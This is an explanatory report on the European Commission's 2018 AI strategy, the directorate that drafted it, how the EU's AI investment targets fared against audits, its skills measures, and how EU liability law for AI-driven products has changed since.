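# The European Commission's 2018 Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" and the Directorate Behind It

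## How the Declaration and the Communication came about

"Artificial Intelligence for Europe" is a policy paper, known as a Communication, in which the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), set out the Union's first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). It is numbered COM(2018) 237 final and dated 25 April 2018. The strategy has three aims, or pillars: to raise investment in AI and spread its use across the economy, to prepare for changes in work and society, and to ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Two weeks earlier, on 10 April, 24 of the EU's then 28 member countries and Norway had signed a Declaration of Cooperation on AI, with three headings that nearly match these aims. Either the governments shaped the strategy, or they signed up to a plan that the Commission had already made.

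### The Commission and its papers

The Commission has one commissioner from each member state, and the commissioners decide collectively. Permanent departments called directorates-general work under them and are divided into directorates, then units. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, or DG CNECT (also written DG CONNECT), handles digital policy. Its officials promote digital skills, help fund the creative sector and enforce EU rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. The European Commission's *Management plan 2019* (2019) explains that each department derives its actions for the year from the Commission's priorities and strategic objectives.

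The Commission's most important power is proposing EU laws. A proposed law normally goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit. Both can amend it, and both must agree before it becomes binding. A Communication starts no such procedure. The Commission uses it to tell the other institutions what it thinks and what it plans to do, and they don't have to respond. The EU treaties list regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions as the Union's legal acts, but not Communications, and a government that ignores a Communication breaks no law. In 2018 the Commission took care to say that its investment goal for the 2020s "does not pre-empt any decision" on the EU's next long-term budget, which was for the member states and Parliament to settle. A Communication does create political expectations, because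 it gives other institutions and the press a list of promises with dates.

### Directorate A

Directorate A handled AI within DG CNECT. In April 2018 it was most likely called "Digital Industry", the name used in an undated profile of its director, Lucilla Sioli, by the European Internet Forum, a Brussels discussion forum. By the time of a later profile on the forum's site, the name had become "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry", and it was still the same when the directorate worked on the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI.

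Sioli is an economist who joined the Commission in 1997 and had previously run its unit for the digital economy and skills. The older profile describes the directorate's mission as competitiveness, growth and jobs. Its staff coordinated the EU's strategy for digitising industry and developed AI policy. They also funded research in microelectronics, embedded software, photonics, robotics and AI, and managed the public-private partnerships in those fields. The profile does not list regulation among the directorate's tasks. As part of this work, Cécile Huet, deputy head of Unit A1 (Robotics and AI), explained a 2018 call for robotics projects to applicants in *Digital Innovation Hubs in Horizon 2020*, named after the EU research programme of the time. In July 2018 she presented the new strategy to AI researchers at a scientific conference. Research funding takes up a large part of the outline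 in her slides, Huet (2018), *Artificial Intelligence strategy for Europe*.

The officials who funded AI research and promoted its use in industry later came to write the rules for it as well. A conference profile, *Lucilla Sioli*, adds semiconductors to her field and mentions the AI Act and the Chips Act, the EU's law on semiconductors. Berlucchi, in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, credits her with leading the work on the AI Act under the political guidance of Commissioner Thierry Breton.

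In 2024 the Commission turned the directorate into the European AI Office, which helps to carry out the AI Act. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) describes this as a restructuring of the former Department A, with Sioli remaining its head. The change took effect on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. Bonini (2024), in *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*, reported a plan for 140 employees in five units. By 2026 the office had six units, listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office*: excellence in AI and robotics, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. It also had a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. The list of units still includes robotics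 but no longer includes microelectronics and photonics.

The Commission puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125. Agence Europe put it at 140, with 40 working on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, days before the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the Office advertised 40 more posts for technical experts, lawyers and operations staff, as De Biase (2026) reported in *L'AI Office si rafforza*.

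Directorate A very probably drafted much of the Communication, since it was in charge of AI policy and its staff presented the strategy in public. But the Communication lists no authors, and there is no public record of who drafted which part. Other departments must have contributed, because the text covers product liability, employment and education, which are outside DG CNECT's field. The commissioners adopted it collectively. Its political leads were Andrus Ansip, the vice-president in charge of the Digital Single Market, and Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy and society.

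### The requests of 2017

The European Parliament acted first. On 16 February 2017 it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics with recommendations to the Commission, a form that Parliament uses to ask for legislation. Parliament's *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) later cited this resolution. In May 2017 the Commission reviewed its strategy for the Digital Single Market, the project of common digital rules across the EU, and stressed that Europe should build on its science, industry and startups to reach a leading position in AI.

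AI had been high on the Council's agenda since Estonia hosted a digital summit in September 2017, the European Commission later wrote in an annex to the Coordinated Plan, the joint plan on AI of December 2018. In October 2017 the European Council, the meeting of the heads of state or government, asked the Commission "to put forward a European approach to artificial intelligence". It spoke of a "sense of urgency" about trends such as AI and wanted high ethical standards and strong protection for personal data and digital rights. When the Communication appeared, the Commission's press release *Artificial intelligence* presented it as an answer to this request.

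The short invitation called for an approach and specified only the standards that approach should respect. It did not prescribe a form, so the Commission could have proposed legislation, but it chose to write a policy paper.

### What the governments signed

The governments signed the Declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), at the Commission's Digital Day in Brussels. It is a few pages long without the signatures. In it, they agree to cooperate on three matters. The first is strengthening Europe's AI technology and industry and spreading AI through the economy, with easier access to data held by public bodies. The second is addressing socio-economic challenges, such as the transformation of labour markets and the need to retrain workers. The third is ensuring an adequate legal and ethical framework that builds on EU fundamental rights and values.

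Fourteen more specific undertakings follow, worded so weakly or broadly that it would be hard to show that a government had broken any of them. Four begin with "exchange", for instance exchanging views on ethical and legal frameworks or on the effects of AI on labour markets, and another four begin with "contribute". The governments agree to "consider" giving research and innovation funds to AI "as a matter of priority", but no sum appears in the text. The strongest verb, "ensure", appears in one of the broadest undertakings, that humans remain at the centre of AI's development, deployment and decision-making.

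The signatories also committed to assessing progress regularly. They did not set a date for the first assessment, name a body to carry it out or choose a measure of success.

Djeffal (2018), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way*, took a more hopeful view. He called the Declaration an informal agreement and conceded that its promise to exchange views on law and ethics left each country some leeway. But he saw something new in the attempt to treat research, the economy and society together at a time when other powers spoke of AI as a race, and he compared it to the European Coal and Steel Community, from which the EU grew. The comparison is generous, because the 2018 signatories did not create anything like that community's supranational authority, which Djeffal notes had powers of its own.

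The signatories' rank is also consistent with an informal agreement. Seven of the 25 held the title of minister, including those from Ireland, Spain and Sweden. Most of the others were state secretaries, deputy ministers or senior officials. Italy and Austria sent their deputy permanent representatives in Brussels, and Luxembourg sent an ambassador.

Accounts differ on how many countries took part, mainly because the number grew. According to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 24 member states, including the United Kingdom, and Norway signed on 10 April. Romania, Greece and Cyprus joined in May and Croatia in July. The Commission's statement in the Coordinated Plan that all member states and Norway had signed was therefore correct for December 2018 but not for April. The headline of Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and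 Norway to boost artificial intelligence* was premature, though the article itself gives the right figure. In that article, a Commission official attributes the absence of Cyprus, Greece and Romania to procedure rather than opposition, which is believable given how soon they joined.

### Whose plan it was

Most of the evidence suggests that the Commission had settled the outline of its strategy before the governments signed. On 9 March 2018 it opened applications for an expert group on AI and announced an AI initiative for April. According to the press release, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), the group was to advise on building "a broad and diverse community of stakeholders in a 'European AI Alliance'". The same phrase appeared in the Declaration a month later. The Commission may have supplied it, or the press office may have borrowed it from a draft of the Declaration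 that was already circulating in early March. Either way, the Alliance was part of the Commission's public plans before any government had signed up to it.

The three pillars also predate the signing. In the second half of March, Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy*, drawing partly on a leaked draft, reported that the Communication would cover industrial and technological capacity, ethical and legal issues, and socio-economic challenges. On 10 April Gabriel told the press that the Commission had that day received "confirmation" that its three areas of work matched what member states and citizens expected, which implies that it had already chosen them. The governments also knew that a Communication was coming, since the Declaration mentions that the Commission will adopt one in April. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Dr. Bertolini was invited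 at the EU Commission "Digital Day 2018"* records that one of the Digital Day panels was titled "Paving the way for the EU Artificial Intelligence Initiative".

However, when a journalist asked Gabriel about disagreements during the drafting of the Declaration, she answered that convergences had prevailed "today", which suggests that there was something to negotiate. Governments also had other ways of reaching the Commission. In March 2018, for example, ministers in the Competitiveness Council stressed that companies should keep developing and adopting AI, robotics and big data, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency note for the lunch debate on artificial intelligence* (2018). Influence through such channels would leave little trace in the texts.

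The draft's spending figures changed between March and 25 April, and so did the order of its topics. It listed ethics and law before jobs and skills, whereas the Communication follows the Declaration's order. The Declaration is unlikely to explain the new figures, since it contains none. Someone may have changed the order to align the two documents, but this change is minor.

The Declaration probably mattered more for what the Commission felt able to propose next. The Communication announced that the Commission would agree a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of 2018, and named the Declaration as the basis. Most public spending on research and nearly all spending on schools is national, so a strategy without the governments would have covered little. The Commission called the Declaration a "strong political endorsement", which seems accurate. The heads of government had ordered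 a strategy in October 2017, the Commission designed it, and the governments then approved the design in outline.

### First reactions

Business and trade unions received the Communication fairly well. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported positive responses from the employers' federation BusinessEurope and the European Trade Union Confederation, among others. The Commission had not yet asked anything of companies, so they had little to lose by approving. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Policy Brief* summed up the contents as concrete research funding, clear social goals and "more thinking about everything else".

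Industry groups complained about other EU proposals, which could become binding. In BusinessEurope's *Europe favours a responsible Digital Single Market* (2018), the federation's director general, Markus Beyrer, supported the investment and the expert group but called the existing liability rules "fit for purpose". The federation also accused the Commission of hampering AI through its ePrivacy proposal, a bill on the confidentiality of electronic communications. DIGITALEUROPE (2018), which represents technology companies, complained about ePrivacy too, along with copyright reform, consumer rules and the draft regulation on online platforms. The software companies' association BSA (2018) welcomed the strategy and asked for more ambition.

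The consumer organisation BEUC was dissatisfied for the opposite reason. It wanted more concrete action on liability and safety. Gabriel and the industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, gave assurances that humans would stay in command, but these did not persuade BEUC.

In January 2019, industriAll Europe (2019), the federation of industrial workers' unions, welcomed the Commission's investment targets, saying they would help European companies keep their place in world markets.

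## Investment, data, jobs and skills: what was promised and what followed

The investment targets that the industrial unions welcomed were calculated from a rough estimate. In the Communication, the European Commission put public and private spending on AI research and development (R&D) in the EU at €4-5 billion in 2017. It had no direct count, so it took total government and company R&D spending on information and communication technology and assumed that about 13% went to AI, the same share as in its own research budget for the field since 2014. Companies may divide their budgets differently, so the true figure could have been well above or below this. The corporate part came to about €4 billion, which the Commission called consistent with recent findings by the consultancy McKinsey. Yet elsewhere the Communication quotes a McKinsey estimate of only €2.4-3.2 billion for private AI investment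 in Europe in 2016.

### From €4 billion to €20 billion

The Commission promised to raise AI spending under Horizon 2020 by about 70%, to around €1.5 billion for 2018-2020, or €500 million a year. It expected the money to trigger another €2.5 billion through public-private partnerships in fields such as robotics and big data, in which industry helps to plan the research and invests alongside the EU. The resulting €4 billion was about a fifth of the more than €20 billion the Commission was aiming for by the end of 2020. Reaching that total depended on governments and companies outside the partnerships making "similar investment efforts", which would bring investment to around €7 billion a year. The €7 billion looks like the lower end of the baseline raised by the same 70%, though the Commission does not spell out this step.

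The target of at least €20 billion was a total for the three years to the end of 2020. At the 2017 rate of €4-5 billion a year, the EU would have spent €12-15 billion over that period anyway, so it needed only €5-8 billion more. The wording is easy to misread as a fourfold rise in yearly spending, because the Commission gave the annual figure and then wrote that the EU should increase it to "at least EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020". For the following decade, the Commission did want more than €20 billion every year, nearly three times the yearly average of about €7 billion under the earlier target. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, also treats the earlier target as a three-year total and the later one as annual.

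The European Court of Auditors found no documented assessment that justified either investment target, including the €20 billion a year, or divided it between public and private money (*EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens*, 2024, the Swedish edition of Special Report 08/2024). It also found that the Commission had not specified how to measure progress.

### Whether the EU reached the targets

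*AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimated that the EU's 27 members invested €12.7-16 billion in AI in 2020. Three of its six authors worked at DG CNECT. The report multiplied economy-wide spending in each of ten categories by an estimate of AI's share. For software and computer hardware, for example, it used AI's share of the world's information technology patents, about 1.3% in the higher scenario. The lower scenario uses patents and publications since 2000 and the higher one uses those since 2010, so the range reflects the choice of period rather than a margin of error.

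Evas and colleagues compared investment in 2020 with the annual target and found that the EU had reached 64-80% of it. They did not test the earlier target of €20 billion in total for 2018-2020, but they estimated that investment grew by 43-51% in 2019 and by 20-28% in 2020. Working backwards from the 2020 figure at these rates gives a three-year total of roughly €31-37 billion, far above the earlier target. The European Court of Auditors also concluded that investment had exceeded that target.

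But the two figures measure different things. The Commission set its target for R&D, whereas Evas and colleagues also counted the pay of AI specialists and university teachers, staff training, software, equipment, brands and design, because a technology used across the economy needs more than research. R&D made up only about 30% of their total, or €4.8 billion in 2020. That is within the range the Commission had estimated for 2017 and well short of €7 billion. R&D spending rose by about €0.9 billion in 2020, so the 2019 figure was about €3.9 billion. If 2018 was no higher, the three years add up to at most about €12.5 billion. Including the United Kingdom, still a member in 2018, would add no more than about €1.5 billion. The methods differ too much to prove that R&D spending stood still after 2017, but the EU probably missed the target for R&D alone, even though it comfortably passed it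 on the broader measure.

Some of the measured growth may also reflect company accounting more than new investment. In 2019 the estimate for Ireland rose by 208%, which JRC researchers link to multinationals moving assets and sales proceeds to Irish subsidiaries. In 2020 Ireland ranked third in the EU, behind France and Germany, with just over €2 billion.

The EU compares less well with the United States. Evas and colleagues put investment in 2020 at €10.7 billion in the EU and €21.2 billion in the United States, leaving out most spending on skills because there were no comparable American data. The gap had more than doubled since 2018. The Commission had justified its targets partly by pointing to investment on other continents, but it left them unchanged when it revised the Coordinated Plan in 2021.

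It is harder to establish whether the EU has since invested €20 billion a year. At the time of the audit, the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023 because the JRC's assignment covered only 2019-2021. If growth had continued, investment on the broad measure would probably have passed €20 billion within a year or two of 2020, but this would not show whether R&D investment had reached that level.

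### The EU's own money

The Commission nearly kept the promise about its own budget. The European Court of Auditors counted €1.4 billion in AI grants for 2018-2020, against the €1.5 billion promised, although €0.2 billion of this went to countries outside the EU. The auditors found the grants by searching project titles for terms such as "machine learning". For 2014-2017, the same method found only €0.4 billion, while the Commission had reported around €1.1 billion. On the auditors' count, spending rose by much more than 70%, though researchers may also have become more likely to mention AI in their project titles.

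The partnerships in robotics and big data also reached their goals, according to the Commission and the companies involved. The partnerships, which began in 2014 and 2015 and ran to 2020, reported €4.8 billion of private investment against a goal of €4.1 billion. The auditors could not confirm this figure because it came from an anonymised survey. The successor partnership, covering 2021-2027, has a private investment goal of only €1.3 billion.

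The Commission and the auditors disagree most sharply about AI funding in 2021 and 2022. The Commission had planned to spend €1 billion a year on AI from Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, and the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the spread of digital technology. The auditors counted €1.4 billion for the two years, €600 million less than planned. They blamed the late start of Horizon Europe, whose first work programme appeared only in June 2021. In its replies to the audit, the Commission said it had mobilised more than €3 billion and so exceeded its plan.

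The two figures could both be correct, because the institutions counted differently. The auditors added up grants that the Commission had signed, while the Commission counted money in its calls for proposals, some of which would become grants only later. The Commission also had a new system for marking the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe. This catches projects that a search of titles would miss, but it may also include projects in which AI plays a small part. The auditors' figure is more useful for judging whether the money had reached researchers on time, and the Commission did not deny the delay.

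### The Coordinated Plan and the tools for companies

Most of the €20 billion had to come from governments and companies, and the Coordinated Plan of December 2018 was meant to bring the governments in. It contained 60 actions, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states, none of them binding. Every government was to adopt an AI strategy by June 2019. According to the European Court of Auditors, ten had published one by then, five of them before the Plan existed, and in mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none. The Commission regards the other 23 strategies as proof that the Plan worked. The Plan probably hurried some governments along, but only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year goals for public spending on AI.

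The Plan called for yearly reviews, but they did not take place. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, on the revised 2021 Plan. Of the 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022, 20 were late.

The European Commission planned several connected services for companies. The Communication gives the example of a small firm that makes metal parts for cars. The firm would turn to its regional innovation hub, perhaps at a science park, and experts from the hub would visit the factory, study the production process and propose an improvement using AI. The EU would pay part of the cost. An "AI-on-demand platform" would offer algorithms, data and computing power online, and developers could take their products to testing facilities. After 2020 the Commission wanted to combine these facilities with regulatory sandboxes, a form of supervised trial that later became part of the AI Act.

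All of these services now exist, but arrived late. EU law required a network of European Digital Innovation Hubs by April 2022, yet most of the first 136 hubs began work in January 2023. The Commission set up four testing facilities that year, for farming and food, health care, manufacturing and smart cities. It had committed about €111 million to them, compared with the €1.5 billion mentioned in the 2018 Plan. It had not yet chosen the consortium to build the version of the platform financed by Digital Europe, partly because it had to repeat the call for proposals. The auditors traced much of the delay to the late adoption of the Digital Europe Programme.

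In its replies to the auditors, the European Commission reported that the hubs, testing facilities and platform were in operation. It cited more than 193,510 items on the platform, which is weak evidence that small companies use it. It accepted the auditors' recommendation to give these companies a single point of access, and proposed the hubs for this role. The Communication had already promised in 2018 that the platform would be a single access point.

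A pilot scheme to support private investment in AI and blockchain companies was meant to help raise about €1.3 billion in ten years, and had paid out €394 million by the end of 2022. The European Court of Auditors looked up 20 of the companies and found good evidence of innovation in AI or blockchain for six. More than half of the money had gone to companies outside the EU.

### Data

The Commission's 2018 data policy relied on opening up public information and persuading companies to share their data. Together with the Communication, the Commission proposed an updated directive on public sector information and issued guidance for companies on sharing data. It asked companies to recognise the value of letting others reuse their non-personal data, including for training AI, but did not require them to allow such reuse. A new support centre would give legal and technical help.

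When the auditors examined the support centre, they found only an inactive blog. A separate EU project, the Data Spaces Support Centre, had begun in October 2022 and was building a new website.

By then the Commission had turned to legislation. The Data Governance Act of 2022 regulates services that broker data between organisations and the reuse of unpublished data held by public bodies. The Data Act of 2023, which has applied since September 2025, sets out when data holders must share their data with others. These laws go well beyond what the Communication proposed for private data. The auditors thought it was too early for the laws to have raised investment in AI.

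### New targets

In its replies, the European Commission accepted that it should reassess the investment targets, since the rise of generative AI meant the 2018 figure "can no longer serve as a benchmark". It planned to work with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to measure public and private investment before setting a new target. But it refused to agree on national targets, which it feared would fragment investment and lead countries to duplicate each other's work in popular areas. It also refused to track AI spending across the whole EU budget or to adopt performance indicators specific to AI, mainly because of the administrative burden.

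Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) called the number of rejected recommendations unusually high. It also quotes Robert Praas of the Brussels think tank CEPS, who suspected that the Commission had too few staff able to carry out its plans. Tracking is a burden, but without it the Commission will find it hard to avoid another argument like the one over 2021 and 2022.

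The member states largely took the Commission's side. Ministers agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) that the 2018 targets were no longer useful, and asked for "well-founded, future-proof" ones and a revised Coordinated Plan. Like the Commission, they warned against prescriptive national targets. That position suits governments, because an EU-wide target does not commit any of them to a sum.

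In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. This includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total. Spread over ten years, €200 billion would equal the old target of €20 billion a year. However, the total combines private pledges with public money meant to attract more investment, so it does not measure how much the EU actually invests each year.

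### Jobs and skills

The European Commission named three challenges in the pillar on work and society, which has no headline figure. The first was to teach people basic digital skills, which a third of the workforce lacked, and skills that machines cannot replace, such as critical thinking and creativity. The second was to help workers whose jobs AI was most likely to transform or eliminate, and to ensure that everyone, including the self-employed, had access to social protection. The third was to train more AI specialists in the EU, persuade them to stay and attract others from abroad. Europe had at least 350,000 vacancies for specialists in information and communication technology at the time.

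The Commission acknowledged that it was hard to determine how many jobs AI would create or destroy, and gave no forecast. It cited OECD research to argue that AI could have a greater effect on lower-skilled jobs, whereas digital technology had so far mainly automated middle-skilled ones. It warned that inequality between people, regions and industries could grow without early action.

The EU has little power to take such action itself. Member states pay for most schooling, retraining and social protection. The treaties let the EU support national policies on education and vocational training, but rule out harmonising national laws in these fields. The Commission's list of measures therefore uses modest verbs such as "support", "encourage" and "invite". The European Court of Auditors left skills out of its audit because the EU's measures were more limited in scope than the national ones.

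Much of the money in the pillar also came from existing budgets. The Commission pointed to €27 billion for skills from EU funds over 2014-2020, a period already more than half over. Of this, €2.3 billion from the European Social Fund was specifically for digital skills. The Commission also promised stronger support for advanced digital skills after 2020, and the Digital Europe Programme includes €0.6 billion for them. This is the smallest of the programme's five main budget lines and less than a third of the €2.1 billion for AI.

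Advanced courses mostly serve future specialists rather than workers at risk from automation. The JRC's estimates show a similar imbalance. Skills were the largest category of AI investment in 2020, but most of that was pay for specialists and university teachers. Evas and colleagues put training by employers at less than €0.3 billion, under 2% of the total. That figure is especially crude because it is based on the assumption that AI's share of training equals its share of the world's patents.

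Three of the Commission's promises were aimed more directly at workers. One was to set up retraining schemes in 2018 for occupations at risk of automation, with support from the European Social Fund. The schemes were to build on the Blueprint for sectoral cooperation on skills, in which companies, trade unions, universities and public authorities plan training for an industry together. The Blueprint already covered five sectors, including car making, textiles and tourism, and six more were due to follow, among them construction and steel. This work continued, and in 2020 the Commission launched a broader Pact for Skills that drew on it. But the Blueprint partnerships mostly produced skills strategies and course materials for whole industries. No large scheme specifically for workers in threatened occupations seems to have followed, which makes this promise the weakest of the three in practice.

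The Commission also promised to publish an expert report on AI and the labour market during 2018. The report came out in April 2019 and dealt with digital technology in general. The experts' main recommendations were personal learning accounts for digital skills, which workers could keep when they changed jobs, and social protection that does not depend on the type of employment contract. Both would need national laws and money, so the Commission could not carry them out itself.

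The promise to widen the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund led to new rules, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2021. The fund helps to pay for retraining and job searches after large redundancies, and the Commission wanted it to cover job losses from digitisation and automation as well as from companies moving production abroad. Governments can now apply whatever the cause of a restructuring, and the usual threshold has fallen from 500 redundancies to 200. The fund still pays only after people have lost their jobs, although the Commission had called for an "anticipatory approach" in the Communication. It is also of little use if AI removes a few posts at a time in many different companies, or if employers simply stop hiring.

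## The ethical and legal pillar: existing law, ethics guidelines and liability

The EU has far more power over the third pillar than over jobs and schools, because it can pass binding laws on data protection, product safety and liability. The Communication nevertheless proposed no law on AI. It started from the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, such as human dignity, democracy and equality, and from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets out the rights of people in the EU. It then argued that existing law already provided a "strong and balanced" framework for these values, which could set a global standard.

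The Communication's main example of existing law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. With some exceptions, the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. The other examples were the laws that require manufacturers to make safe products and to pay for the harm that defective ones cause.

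The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, a month after the Communication, so the Commission was relying partly on a law that nobody had yet tested on AI. It promised to follow the results closely. It also counted on proposals that Parliament and the Council had not yet passed, including the ePrivacy proposal, which business groups disliked and the Commission withdrew in 2025.

The Commission planned ethics guidelines, which it called a "first step". Experts and interest groups were to draft them by the end of 2018. The Commission would review existing laws only "if necessary", and it committed in a footnote to keeping any new rules friendly to innovation.

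In one sentence of the pillar, the Commission wrote that self-regulation "can provide a first set of benchmarks" for judging new uses of AI, but that public authorities must ensure that the legal framework respects fundamental rights. Companies' own codes could therefore serve as early benchmarks, but would not replace the law or determine what it should require. The sentence does not promise legislation, since the authorities might conclude that the existing framework was sufficient, so both supporters and opponents of an AI law could accept the wording.

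### Risks named and risks left out

The risks the Commission listed were safety and liability, criminal use and attacks, bias, and discrimination. It explained in a footnote that biased training data can lead to biased results. It also wanted people to know whether they were dealing with a machine, and raised open questions about copyright and patents for works made with AI.

The Communication does not propose banning any use of AI. It refers to face recognition only once, as an example of AI software, with no mention of surveillance. It also does not sort AI systems into classes by risk. It notes that both general and sector-specific rules might need review, but does not specify which uses of AI deserve stricter rules.

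"Artificial Intelligence for Europe" also doesn't discuss loss of human control. The closest passage warns that advanced robots "may act in ways that were not envisaged" when they were first switched on, which the Commission treated as a matter of product safety and compensation. The Commission must have known about the wider concern, because the models it cited for its ethics guidelines included the Asilomar AI principles, a 2017 list by researchers and others that calls for strict control of self-improving systems. In 2018 most policymakers probably thought such systems were too remote to plan for.

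### A robot that learns after the sale

Liability was the only legal problem the Commission examined in detail at the time. Suppose a household robot learns a faster route through the kitchen months after it was bought, and knocks over a visitor, who breaks her wrist. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the producer of a defective product was strictly liable for such an injury, meaning it had to pay even if it had not been careless. But the visitor had to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury.

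The first difficulty is what counts as a product. The 1985 Directive covered movable items, including the robot and, in practice, its built-in software. If the dangerous route came from an app the family had downloaded from another company, it was unclear whether the Directive applied. If the route came from an online service's map data, the Directive probably did not apply, because it did not make service providers liable.

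The producer escaped liability if the defect had probably arisen after the product went into circulation, and this robot was harmless when it left the factory. The visitor could reply that a robot able to learn to act dangerously was defective from the start. The producer might still win by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

To prove any of this, the visitor would need to know why the robot chose that route. The evidence would probably be in the producer's records, which the Directive gave her no right to see. She could sue the family instead, but in most countries she would normally have to show that they had done something wrong, and they may have followed every instruction and installed every update.

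The European Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), a staff paper published with the Communication, discusses most of these difficulties and compares several kinds of accident. In most member states, someone hit by a falling delivery drone can claim from the operator without showing why it fell. Victims of a self-driving car accident can claim directly from the insurer, because insurance is compulsory. In a "smart home", however, an application might switch off a smoke detector to save energy shortly before a fire. The owner would then have to work out which of several companies' devices or services had failed.

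Victims in these examples do best where the law already makes the operator strictly liable and requires insurance, no matter how complicated the technology is. Commission staff asked whether AI in general needed similar rules, perhaps modelled on liability for animals, which are also unpredictable. They left the question open and said that the paper was not a political commitment. They concluded that the 1985 Directive remained adequate "to some extent".

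### From questions to proposals

The Commission passed the questions to an expert group on liability, separate from the group that wrote the ethics guidelines. One half dealt with the 1985 Directive, and the other dealt with new technologies and had to establish whether existing rules were "adapted to the emerging market realities", as quoted in Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product Liability Update*.

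In November 2019, the experts reported that national laws gave victims basic protection, but that AI's complexity and capacity to change could make justified claims too difficult or expensive to pursue. They recommended strict liability for operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public places, such as self-driving vehicles. They also recommended that producers remain liable for defects that appeared after the sale if they still controlled updates, and that the burden of proof shift to a company that had failed to keep the records needed to explain an accident. The experts saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

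In the Communication, the Commission promised to publish its own report on gaps in safety and liability law, and guidance on interpreting the 1985 Directive, by mid-2019. It published the report in February 2020, more than seven months late. The Commission still called the framework "robust and reliable", but it was now considering changes to the definition of a product and to the burden of proof. The guidance seems never to have appeared, and by 2020 it would have had limited value because the Commission was already thinking about rewriting the Directive.

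In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. The Commission did not go that far. In September 2022 it proposed a new Product Liability Directive, which became law, and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which was never adopted.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) would put the visitor in a much stronger position. It expressly makes software a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A digital service that the robot needs for one of its functions counts as a component. When judging whether the robot was defective, a court must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning.

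Under the new Directive, a manufacturer can also no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect lies in software under its control or in the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates counts as having control of the product.

The visitor must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

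The revised Product Liability Directive also keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, though the test now takes account of the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. This could matter a good deal for machines that learn, because their makers may not know what the machines will learn. Member states can remove the defence under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

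The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day covered by neither the old Directive nor the new one. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Products sold before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will go on applying those rules for years.

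Many governments are late in writing the Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expecting to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number that have finished has probably grown. But Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

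Delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there may have to ask the courts to interpret the old rules more broadly, or sue the state for the delay. Laws passed on time may also differ. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals might make it easier to show "excessive difficulties" than the Directive allows.

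### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people whose claims depend on someone's fault, such as a company's careless use of an AI system. It would not have made anyone strictly liable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant discriminated against by a recruitment system.

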